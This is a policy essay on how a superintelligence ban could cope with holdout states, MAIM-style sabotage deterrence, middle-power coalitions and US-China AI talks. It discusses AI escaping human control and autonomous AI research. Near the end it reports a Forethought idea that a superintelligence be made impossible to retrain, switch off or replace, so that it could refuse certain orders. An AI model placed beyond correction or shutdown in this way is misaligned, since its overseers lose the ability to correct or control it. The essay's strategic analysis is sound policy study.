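Neither text has separate rules for a nuclear-armed holdout. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no government that understood superintelligence would want to build it, because leaders do not seek their own destruction. Even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. A leader who saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone might take the gamble, but would probably hesitate if the United States, China, Russia and other powers made clear that they would treat the project as a threat to their own survival. If that warning failed, the piece would accept military action, and even war.

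This reply depends on the holdout believing the threat, and it might not. The fear of nuclear war that restrains North Korea would also restrain the coalition. Data centres would be an easier target than a nuclear arsenal, but the holdout could still retaliate with its warheads. Members would have to risk a nuclear strike to prevent a catastrophe that some of them might consider unlikely.

### Limits that go out of date

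Scher and colleagues point out that if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the largest safe unmonitored cluster shrinks at the same rate. A limit of sixteen chips would fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, the limit would drop below one chip within two years. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and would not want.

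MIRI's main answer is the ban on research. The agency's director could also lower the limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Under the November agreement, approval would require both the United States and China.

Lower limits would not slow a holdout's own progress. If the country with 5,000 chips halved the compute it needed for a given task every year and kept all its chips working, after three years it could do what would have taken 40,000 chips at the start. Members could respond only by keeping it from getting more chips, persuading it to join or attacking it.

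Scher and colleagues claimed in November 2025 that their plan would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it then, but warned that further advances could make it less effective. If training became six times more efficient each year, a model trained a year later at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be as capable as one trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in November 2025.

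## Threatening to sabotage rival AI projects

Governments might sabotage a dangerous AI project abroad even without a treaty authorising it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predict that great powers will threaten to do so. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked first.

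### Why a state would rather sabotage than wait

A state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence because the rival might use it to overcome everyone else's defences, or might lose control of it. Promises of good behaviour would not help much. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that an American assurance would not comfort Russia. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) observes that foreign governments could act on this fear even while it remained deeply uncertain whether what they feared was technically possible.

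In this account, the dangerous moment is an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research without humans and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then become permanent, so a rival would have to act before the process finished.

A state would start by spying on rival AI projects. If it saw a threat, it could covertly disrupt training, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. To keep this escalation under control, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain the steps in advance, build data centres far from cities, learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and develop ways to inspect each other's sites. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments should avoid protecting their projects against sabotage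 in ways that rivals could see as escalation.

MAIM relies on attacking first, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on being able to hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why the ability to hit back matters. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worth making only if its value exceeds:

(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance of destroying the other side's weapons before it can fire them, D is the damage if that fails, and I is the upfront cost. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 90 per cent, the strike must be worth about 12. If π is 10 per cent, it must be worth 910. Well-protected arsenals therefore make it safe to wait. The model assumes that the loser of a race to superintelligence could not hit back at all, which gives each side a reason to move first. That assumption may be too strong. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate,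 Oscar Delaney argues that even a superintelligence might struggle to disable a nuclear arsenal completely, because governments can keep its control systems off outside networks.

### A threat that needs no consent

Any state with the means can threaten sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say the simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaty, though more stable forms would include verification and enforcement. A government that refused to sign any AI agreement would still have to consider that other states might sabotage its data centres. Even a friendly government could provoke them, because its allies would also have reason to fear an AI it could not control.

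*Superintelligence Strategy* has three parts: sabotage, competitiveness and nonproliferation. Competitiveness means that a country should strengthen its own AI and chip industries. Nonproliferation aims to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Against a small holdout, nonproliferation and sabotage would reinforce each other, because a country that cannot buy chips cannot easily replace those it loses to sabotage.

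Holdouts can make threats too. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Members of an AI treaty would therefore have to convince armed outsiders, as well as each other, that no member was building superintelligence.

A threat of sabotage deters only if the state making it can see the rival project and recognise when to act. Its attack must also do lasting damage without provoking a disastrous response. David Abecassis used a similar checklist in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) and concluded that MAIM fell short on several of the criteria.

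### Seeing the project

Large data centres are hard to hide, but they are only part of what a spy would need to find. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that new algorithms and more efficient ways of learning from data may reveal as much about a country's progress as its stock of chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because the company used better methods and needed less hardware than its American competitors.

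Arnold describes two mistakes American analysts could make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that it is racing to superintelligence and recommend an attack. Or they might miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late. If leaders think the second mistake would be fatal, they will tend to risk the first. Both are more likely because there are so many places to watch. At least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, some of them at several sites. Authoritarian states are harder to spy on, and any state that feared sabotage would have good reason to spread false information about its progress.

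Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, which would reduce the danger. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot detect, and it would need the inspections to detect it. The state could instead threaten something easier to see, such as the rival's wider economy, but he notes that states have reason to resist such blackmail.

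Outsiders might have only one or two large data centres to watch in a small holdout state, but they would still struggle to tell what the chips inside were doing.

### Recognising when to act

Hendrycks and Khoja want the threshold for disruption to be intelligence recursion. They write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing their successors without human help. Abecassis objects that this is the last possible moment to react, and that the process might be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months to years. Delaney adds that the argument for MAIM depends on AI progressing at a middle speed, because rivals will not notice in time if progress is too fast, and the leader may never gain a decisive advantage if it is too slow.

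Gradual progress also makes it harder to decide when an attack is justified. AI tools already speed up human researchers, and a developer could increase that help in steps too small to justify an attack, an approach analysts call salami-slicing. A developer could also get closer to automated research without aiming for it, because a model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too. Developers often cannot predict how capable a new model will be, and they can make it more capable after training, so a foreign government would have even more trouble judging its capabilities.

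Hendrycks and Khoja do not think deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test this. Delaney makes the same point about Russian aircraft near NATO's borders. However, a failed power grid or an aircraft on radar is easy to notice, while automated research inside a data centre may not be. A state can deter rivals without specifying its response, but mistakes are more likely if it cannot tell whether anything has happened.

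Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. MIRI's draft agreement draws a similar line. Foreign governments could see when a state crossed that line, but they would then be threatening data centres that might do only harmless work.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings that are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. The two wrote in September 2025 that security at most laboratories was remarkably lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

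Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. His objection is much weaker for a holdout with one large data centre, which would closely resemble Iraq in 1981 or Syria in 2007.

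The damage might not last, because developers save copies of a model as they train it and can return to the last good copy after an attack. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a holdout lost 11 per cent of its chips, a 100-day training run would take about 112 days. If its training methods became six times as efficient each year, an attacker would have to destroy about 59 per cent of its chips to delay it by six months, even if it never replaced them.

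In the war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly. The sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped either, though he warns that the sample is small.

A threat that can only delay a project may not deter it. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state expecting such a strong response would continue regardless. They add that the threat would be useful even if it did, because the state would have to divert money from research to protection and might avoid the riskiest methods. Those effects fall short of preventing superintelligence, so they would not be enough for a treaty that one holdout could defeat.

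A determined holdout could move its chips underground or spread a training run across many sites. Delaney thinks this would take a lot of time and money, giving rivals a chance to catch up. A saboteur might also make the holdout doubt that its model was safe to use, or simply claim to have tampered with it. If better protection made cyberattacks and other sabotage ineffective, only missile strikes would remain, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers dangerously unstable.

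One policy that Delaney says supporters of MAIM might favour is stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what a project is doing and interfere without bombs. But weaker security would also make a model's weights easier to steal, and stolen weights would survive an attack on the data centre. Keeping projects visible and vulnerable, as MAIM requires, therefore conflicts with its authors' aim of keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors.

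### Retaliation by weak and nuclear-armed states

Delaney puts the chance of MAIM working between the United States and China at about 25 per cent, a figure that comes from multiplying three rough personal judgements. He imagines that the United States is ahead and China must decide what to do. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Fear of escalation is one of his main reasons for doubt.

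In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney had earlier questioned whether MAIM could match nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the two critics doubted that retaliation would be reliable or that states could identify their attackers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because the risk of losing a project can deter a state even if it never learns who was responsible. This is a fair reply about whether the threat deters, but a state that blamed the wrong country for an attack could still start a war with that country.

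A coalition thinking of attacking a holdout would have to weigh the danger of the project against the danger of retaliation. Suppose the project has a chance p of killing all of the world's roughly 8 billion people, and an attack has a chance s of stopping it for good. If the holdout has a chance q of retaliating and would kill D people, the attack saves more lives than it costs, on average, when:

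p × s × 8 billion > q × D

The table assumes that an attack has an even chance of stopping the project. Its other figures are also only illustrations.

| Retaliation | Deaths if it happens | Chance of it | Attack saves lives on average if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | 10,000 | 50% | 1 in 800,000 |
| One nuclear weapon on a city | 1 million | 10% | 1 in 40,000 |
| Nuclear war followed by famine | 2 billion | 10% | 1 in 20 |

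A government that took the danger at all seriously would find it easy to justify attacking a weak holdout, and its threat would be credible. But the threshold for attacking is so low that a government could use the same reasoning to excuse bombing almost any large data centre on slight evidence. The formula also leaves out the people the attack would kill and the chance of provoking a wider war by mistake.

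Sabotage is harder to justify against a holdout with a large nuclear arsenal. If it had only a 5 per cent chance of stopping the project for good, the last threshold would rise from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2. Most governments would call an attack reckless on those odds. Delaney warns that the target may see an attack as more aggressive than the attacker intended, because countries increasingly build AI into their armed forces and economies. Covert interference and cyberattacks would be more credible threats than air strikes, but they are also the most likely to only delay the project.

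Any state can try to strengthen its position by threatening to retaliate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully by threatening retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. The United States may move in this direction. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for work on deterring attacks on American AI assets, but warns that publicly naming them as strategic targets could advertise their value and vulnerability. If such deterrence succeeded, it would protect projects that must stay exposed to sabotage for MAIM to work.

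### Enforcing a rule or weakening a rival

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote in *Time* that countries in an agreement to halt advanced AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. The attack might look the same as one under MAIM, but the countries carrying it out would have accepted the same limit. Under MAIM, a state could sabotage a competitor while continuing its own project, so the competitor would have good reason to think the attack was meant to help the attacker win.

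In his review, Delaney expects that Chinese sabotage combined with a rapid Chinese AI build-up would probably make the United States escalate. If China also restrained its own AI development, a negotiated slowdown would be easier to accept. A treaty could use inspections to show that the attackers were restraining themselves, and could specify in advance what would provoke a response.

Without shared limits, sabotage can become routine. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. If they play only once, each does best by sabotaging the other, even though cooperation would give the highest economic growth. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them more reason to cooperate.

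Because a holdout never agreed to the limit, it may see even treaty enforcement as an attack by a rival. Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that pursuing total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage is self-defence. This argument is more convincing from countries that have stopped their own work. It would persuade few holdouts if the members kept powerful models while denying them to everyone else, and it does not remove the legal objections to attacking a danger that is still distant.

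### Promising not to attack

Mazarr thinks MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of the problem. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly from a thousand small steps, with no single moment when one country could seize control of the world. Threats of attack would then create the danger they were meant to prevent, which he and his RAND colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while watching each other closely and keeping up with each other's progress. His main proposal is resilience, including better cybersecurity, preparation for disasters, and AI systems that are hidden, dispersed or protected well enough to survive an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over winning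 the race or restricting AI progress.

Leaders' beliefs about AI could matter as much as its actual capabilities. According to another RAND paper, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect advanced AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. Treaty advocates may therefore persuade governments to stop by warning that superintelligence could escape control, but may prompt them to race or attack by telling them that it would let one country dominate the rest.

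Mazarr's approach, like Narayanan and Kapoor's, would suit a world where AI's harms are survivable. Dispersed and hidden data centres would also be harder to inspect, and if holdouts dispersed and hid theirs too, members would find it harder to stop them by force.

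## When the United States or China is the holdout

India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the NPT, which the United States and the Soviet Union drafted together. If the United States or China refused to join an AI treaty, the treaty would lack one of the two countries that lead the field. That country would also own much of what others need to develop AI, and it could veto any Security Council order against it. The closest nuclear precedent is the long absence of France and China from the NPT.

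### France and China outside the NPT

France and China did not join the NPT until 1992. By common estimates, they together had about 110 warheads when the treaty took effect and more than 750 when they joined. France had promised at the United Nations in 1968 to behave as if it had signed. It still sold Iraq the Osirak reactor and agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for separating plutonium, a contract it abandoned in 1978 under American pressure. China denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly. American officials have long believed that China gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, which would explain how A.Q. Khan got the Chinese design he sold to Libya.

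The treaty survived without France and China partly because the United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the largest arsenals, were already members. French and Chinese weapons added fairly little to a danger that everyone already faced. Both countries had also tested bombs before the 1967 cut-off, so they could join whenever they liked and keep their weapons. When they joined after the Cold War, they gave up almost nothing.

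A ban on superintelligence could not include the same offer. It would require the leading country to give up the work that put it in the lead, and letting that country continue would defeat the purpose of the ban.

### What a missing superpower takes with it

The United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025). An AI treaty would therefore face very different problems depending on whether the United States or China stayed out.

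| Who stays out | Share of AI computing outside the treaty | What members could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| China | 15% | Nvidia's chips, American cloud computing, Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese production |
| United States | 75% | Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese production |
| Both | 90% | The same, but members would be defying both superpowers |

If only China stayed out, members would still have most of the leverage MIRI thinks a partial coalition needs, through control of advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. China's own chip production would be the main gap. If the United States stayed out, members would lose Nvidia's designs and the largest cloud companies. The United States would already have enough chips to exceed MIRI's training limit many times over, so cutting off new supplies could only slow it down.

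### Treaties that went ahead without the major powers

Countries have sometimes banned a weapon over the objections of the states that relied on it most. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids members to possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, and the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. No country has given up a warhead because of the treaty. Campaigners credit it with persuading some investors to sell shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. It also gives governments without nuclear weapons a way to reject the NPT's division between states that may have them and states that may not.

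The Ottawa treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines, achieved much more. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out, but members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosives left behind by wars fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. The treaty may also have influenced some non-members. The United States is not known to have used anti-personnel mines since 1991, except once in Afghanistan in 2002.

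But Russia, a holdout, has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022, and annual mine casualties worldwide had climbed back above 6,000 by 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the mine ban treaty, citing the threat from Russia. India, Pakistan and Israel never drove any member out of the NPT.

The landmine ban worked without the major powers because every mine a member destroys is one fewer for someone to step on, whatever Russia does. Mines were also useful to large armies but rarely decisive, so even some countries outside the treaty could manage without them. Nuclear-armed governments believe their survival depends on their weapons, and the treaty banning nuclear weapons has barely affected them. Superintelligence looks more like nuclear weapons in this respect, at least to a government that expects it to determine who dominates the world.

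### A plan that starts without either superpower

MIRI wrote its draft agreement for the United States and China to lead, but a 2025 plan for middle powers assumes at first that neither will take part. Middle powers here are countries that matter in world politics but cannot realistically compete in a race to superintelligence. According to the plan, they are drifting into a "Vassal's Wager", each allying with a superpower and hoping the winner will respect its independence. Even an ally of the winner would have no say over whether the winner could control the superintelligence it built.

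The proposed agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. These thresholds are meant to let governments sign early without immediately provoking a superpower or paying for sanctions too weak to work. After the agreement took effect, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying their AI services.

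They would also agree on red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. As an outsider crossed more of them, the members would move together from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation. Acting together would make the response predictable and spread any retaliation across the group. As a last resort, members would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence under the UN Charter. Most governments reject that reading of the Charter when the danger is still distant.

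The plan deals more with pressuring countries than with inspecting them. It would rely on separate monitoring rules, such as those in MIRI's draft, and any country that gave in to the pressure would have to accept them.

### Who might join

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement from September, is the best recent evidence of what middle powers will sign. It lists leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Türkiye, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, along with the president of the European Commission. The United States and China are not on the official list as published on 21 September, and neither are Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea. Early news reports disagreed about France. The statement remains open to other leaders.

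The signatories want companies to test models before releasing them and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI systems cross certain capability levels. The text sets no limit on training and contains no threat against anyone who ignores it, so signing it was much easier than joining the proposed coalition would be.

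The table compares possible coalitions with the plan's thresholds, using UN population figures and IMF estimates of 2025 GDP at market exchange rates.

| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Meets both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 countries that signed the September call | 15% | 6% | No |
| Those 20 and the rest of the EU | 25% | 9% | No |
| The same, with Britain, Japan and South Korea | 34% | 12% | No |
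| The same, with Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria | 37% | 21% | Yes |
| The EU and India alone | 22% | 23% | Yes |

Rich countries can easily meet the GDP threshold but do not have enough people to meet the population threshold. The simplest way to meet both is for India and the EU to join the coalition together. Otherwise, the coalition would need several large developing countries, whose governments may care more about getting access to AI than about stopping it.

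The thresholds also omit control of chip production, which would give the coalition most of its power. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make much of what the world needs to produce advanced chips, but together they have only about 7 per cent of world GDP and less than 3 per cent of its population. The EU and India could bring the agreement into force without Taiwan and its chip factories. The drafters might do better to add a third condition, such as control of at least one step in chip production that the superpowers cannot soon replace.

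Middle powers' existing laws are another obstacle. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that middle powers that prohibit anything in this area mostly prohibit particular uses of AI, and only about half of those prohibitions are in binding law. The international debate about red lines is mainly about dangerous capabilities, with proposals that would make developers prove before release that a model lacks them. Governments that joined the coalition would be punishing superpowers for research that most coalition members had not yet banned at home.

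### Pressure on one member at a time

Spreading retaliation across the coalition works only if members stay in it. A critic of the plan pointed out that the United States could make it worthwhile for individual countries to leave early. A supporter agreed that the first version had not dealt with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defected. He also argued that a government would be hard to tempt if it believed its country would lose its independence even in the best outcome of the race. That is plausible for a government that firmly believes this, but in a coalition of 30 or 40 countries, many leaders would have signed for weaker reasons.

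The United States already has the means to apply this pressure. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes an American export-control order of June 2026 that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that in November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempted companies based in the United States. The rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from renting chips abroad, but it also covers Singapore, which signed the September call, and Indonesia and Brazil, two of the populous countries that a coalition without India would need.

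American pressure has also worked on the Netherlands, which has perhaps the most leverage of any country. From 2018, American officials urged the Dutch government not to let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and the government never granted the licence. ASML also depends on the United States, because its subsidiary in California makes the light sources for those machines. Brookings notes that American rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology.

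Still, an embargo on chipmaking machines could work even if only the Dutch government held to it. New factories in the United States could not buy the best machines, and ASML could stop servicing the ones already there. The effect would be slow, since existing factories could keep running for a while.

Taiwan could do more damage sooner, because TSMC makes most of the chips that American AI companies use. But Taiwan relies on American weapons and support to deter a Chinese invasion, so its government seems very unlikely to cut off the United States, especially on behalf of a coalition that hopes China will join. South Korea and Japan, which host tens of thousands of American troops, would face a milder form of the same problem.

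### Sanctions against a state that expects to win

Another objection to the plan is that leaders who think superintelligence is two to five years away would accept enormous losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The drafters concede much of this, writing that even complete economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes total victory is within reach, so the coalition must form early.

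Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, imagines a future in which the United States produces 99 per cent of world GDP, up from about 26 per cent today. Even if world output did not grow, that would add about $85 trillion a year to US GDP. The economists Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare estimated in 2018 that the United States would lose between 2 and 8 per cent of its GDP if it gave up all foreign trade. The higher figure is about $2.4 trillion a year. On these rough numbers, a government that cared only about national income would accept complete isolation for any chance above about 3 per cent of reaching that 99 per cent share.

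This calculation leaves out the danger of losing control of the technology, and no government cares only about income. Voters would also feel the losses immediately and might remove leaders who asked them to wait. Still, the calculation suggests that general sanctions would have little effect on a superpower that believed the prize was real. Refusing to supply chips is more promising because it makes the country less likely to win. But better training methods could more than make up for the chips the country lost each year.

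The plan's supporters reply that it includes stronger measures for this situation. They think economic pressure could at least slow the superpowers and give middle powers time to prepare a military threat. One supporter thinks such a threat would have a good chance of working. But the target would have hundreds or thousands of nuclear warheads. Sabotage between the superpowers would already be dangerous, and most middle powers are far less able to defend themselves.

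### Which superpower would join first

The drafters hope that growing membership will eventually change the superpowers' calculations. Either one could badly weaken its rival by joining, because the rival would then be isolated from almost every other country. The arrangement has a tipping point, as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did, but here a single country's decision to join could be enough to reach it.

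A simple model shows when a superpower would make that choice. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1 to it, that losing the race and losing control of a superintelligence are both worth 0, and that a halt everywhere is worth v. Let w be its chance of winning the race, c the chance that the winner loses control, and s the chance that the enlarged coalition manages to stop the remaining superpower. Joining is better when:

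s × v > w × (1 − c)

The table sets v at 0.5. The other figures are also only illustrations.

| Superpower | Chance of winning (w) | Chance the winner loses control (c) | Joins if the coalition's chance of success (s) exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 70% | 10% | Never joins |
| Follower | 30% | 10% | 54% |
| Leader | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Follower | 30% | 50% | 30% |

The country that is behind should therefore join first, and in 2026 that is probably China. In this example, the leading country will not join if it thinks it can control superintelligence, however strong the coalition is. Convincing the American government of the danger would change the result more than adding members would.

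China's entry would help the coalition less than the plan implies. American companies do not depend on Chinese factories for AI chips, though China could withhold minerals that American industry needs. China's membership might also make the coalition look like an anti-American alliance, and countries that depend on the United States for defence might leave.

### Bargaining from inside the American camp

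Forethought gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. It thinks American companies will probably develop superintelligence, but it is unsure which superpower will get there first, so it thinks the United States needs its allies. It says countries such as Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and others in Europe should help the United States beat China and insist on continued access to the most advanced AI, including for their armed forces.

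Forethought argues that the allies need a threat to back up the bargain. If Washington cut them off and Beijing did not, they should be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments now consider acceptable. It also suggests that allies host secure data centres for American companies, invest heavily in them and eventually demand switches that would let the allies disable data centres in the United States if Washington broke the agreement.

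If the United States still seemed to be heading for total dominance, its allies should ask for a pause or slowdown. They should also demand that it design superintelligence to refuse any order to crush other countries. This safeguard would bind the United States only if nobody there could retrain the system, switch it off or replace it with a more obedient one. Forethought recognises that this would permanently hand political and military power to an AI, which Americans might consider insane, and that foreign governments would find the arrangement very hard to verify.

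Both plans use the allies' position in the chip supply chain as leverage. The coalition would use it to stop the race, while Forethought would use it to get a share of the benefits. Supplying chips to an American laboratory cannot serve both purposes. Helping the United States makes sense if its engineers can probably control what they build and its government will keep its promises. If the engineers cannot control the technology, access to it would not protect the allies from the consequences. Helping the United States also seems much easier for a government to start now, because it builds on existing alliances and does not need 20 per cent of the world's population to agree.

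A government could try some of both, for instance by hosting American data centres while supporting international inspections. The United Arab Emirates signed the September call and depends on American approval for its AI chips. But a country whose economy and defence rely on American AI will find it harder to join an embargo later.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China began talks on AI without waiting for a coalition to bring them together. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reported on their first intergovernmental talks about AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a new dialogue (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*).

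Chinese and American teams discussed AI in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced regular exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls this the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that it might cover uncontrollable autonomous AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

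Even an incident channel, which is much less than a treaty, takes some work to set up. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

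On 10 November Bessent said that in the next round of talks the United States and China would share methods for testing AI and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. Three days before that date, in a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that they go on to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It is unclear whether the meeting took place as planned.

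Trump and Xi had meanwhile met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement would govern how armies use AI, so a country could keep to it while training a superintelligence.

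### What each government says about binding limits

Trump has rejected international control in almost every form. He says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reports. He has also said that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, and that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). That belief gives him little reason to accept a halt, though his interest in moderate rules might extend to testing or incident reports.

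China speaks more favourably about international rules than the United States does. Its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, Yeni Şafak reports, a position China also took at the Geneva talks in 2024. In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). None of these statements commits China to a limit on training or to foreign inspectors in its data centres. A country that is behind also has an interest in rules that would slow the leader.

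Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. China has not publicly endorsed that description, nor has it offered to stop its most advanced training if the United States does the same, so nobody knows whether it would accept a binding limit.
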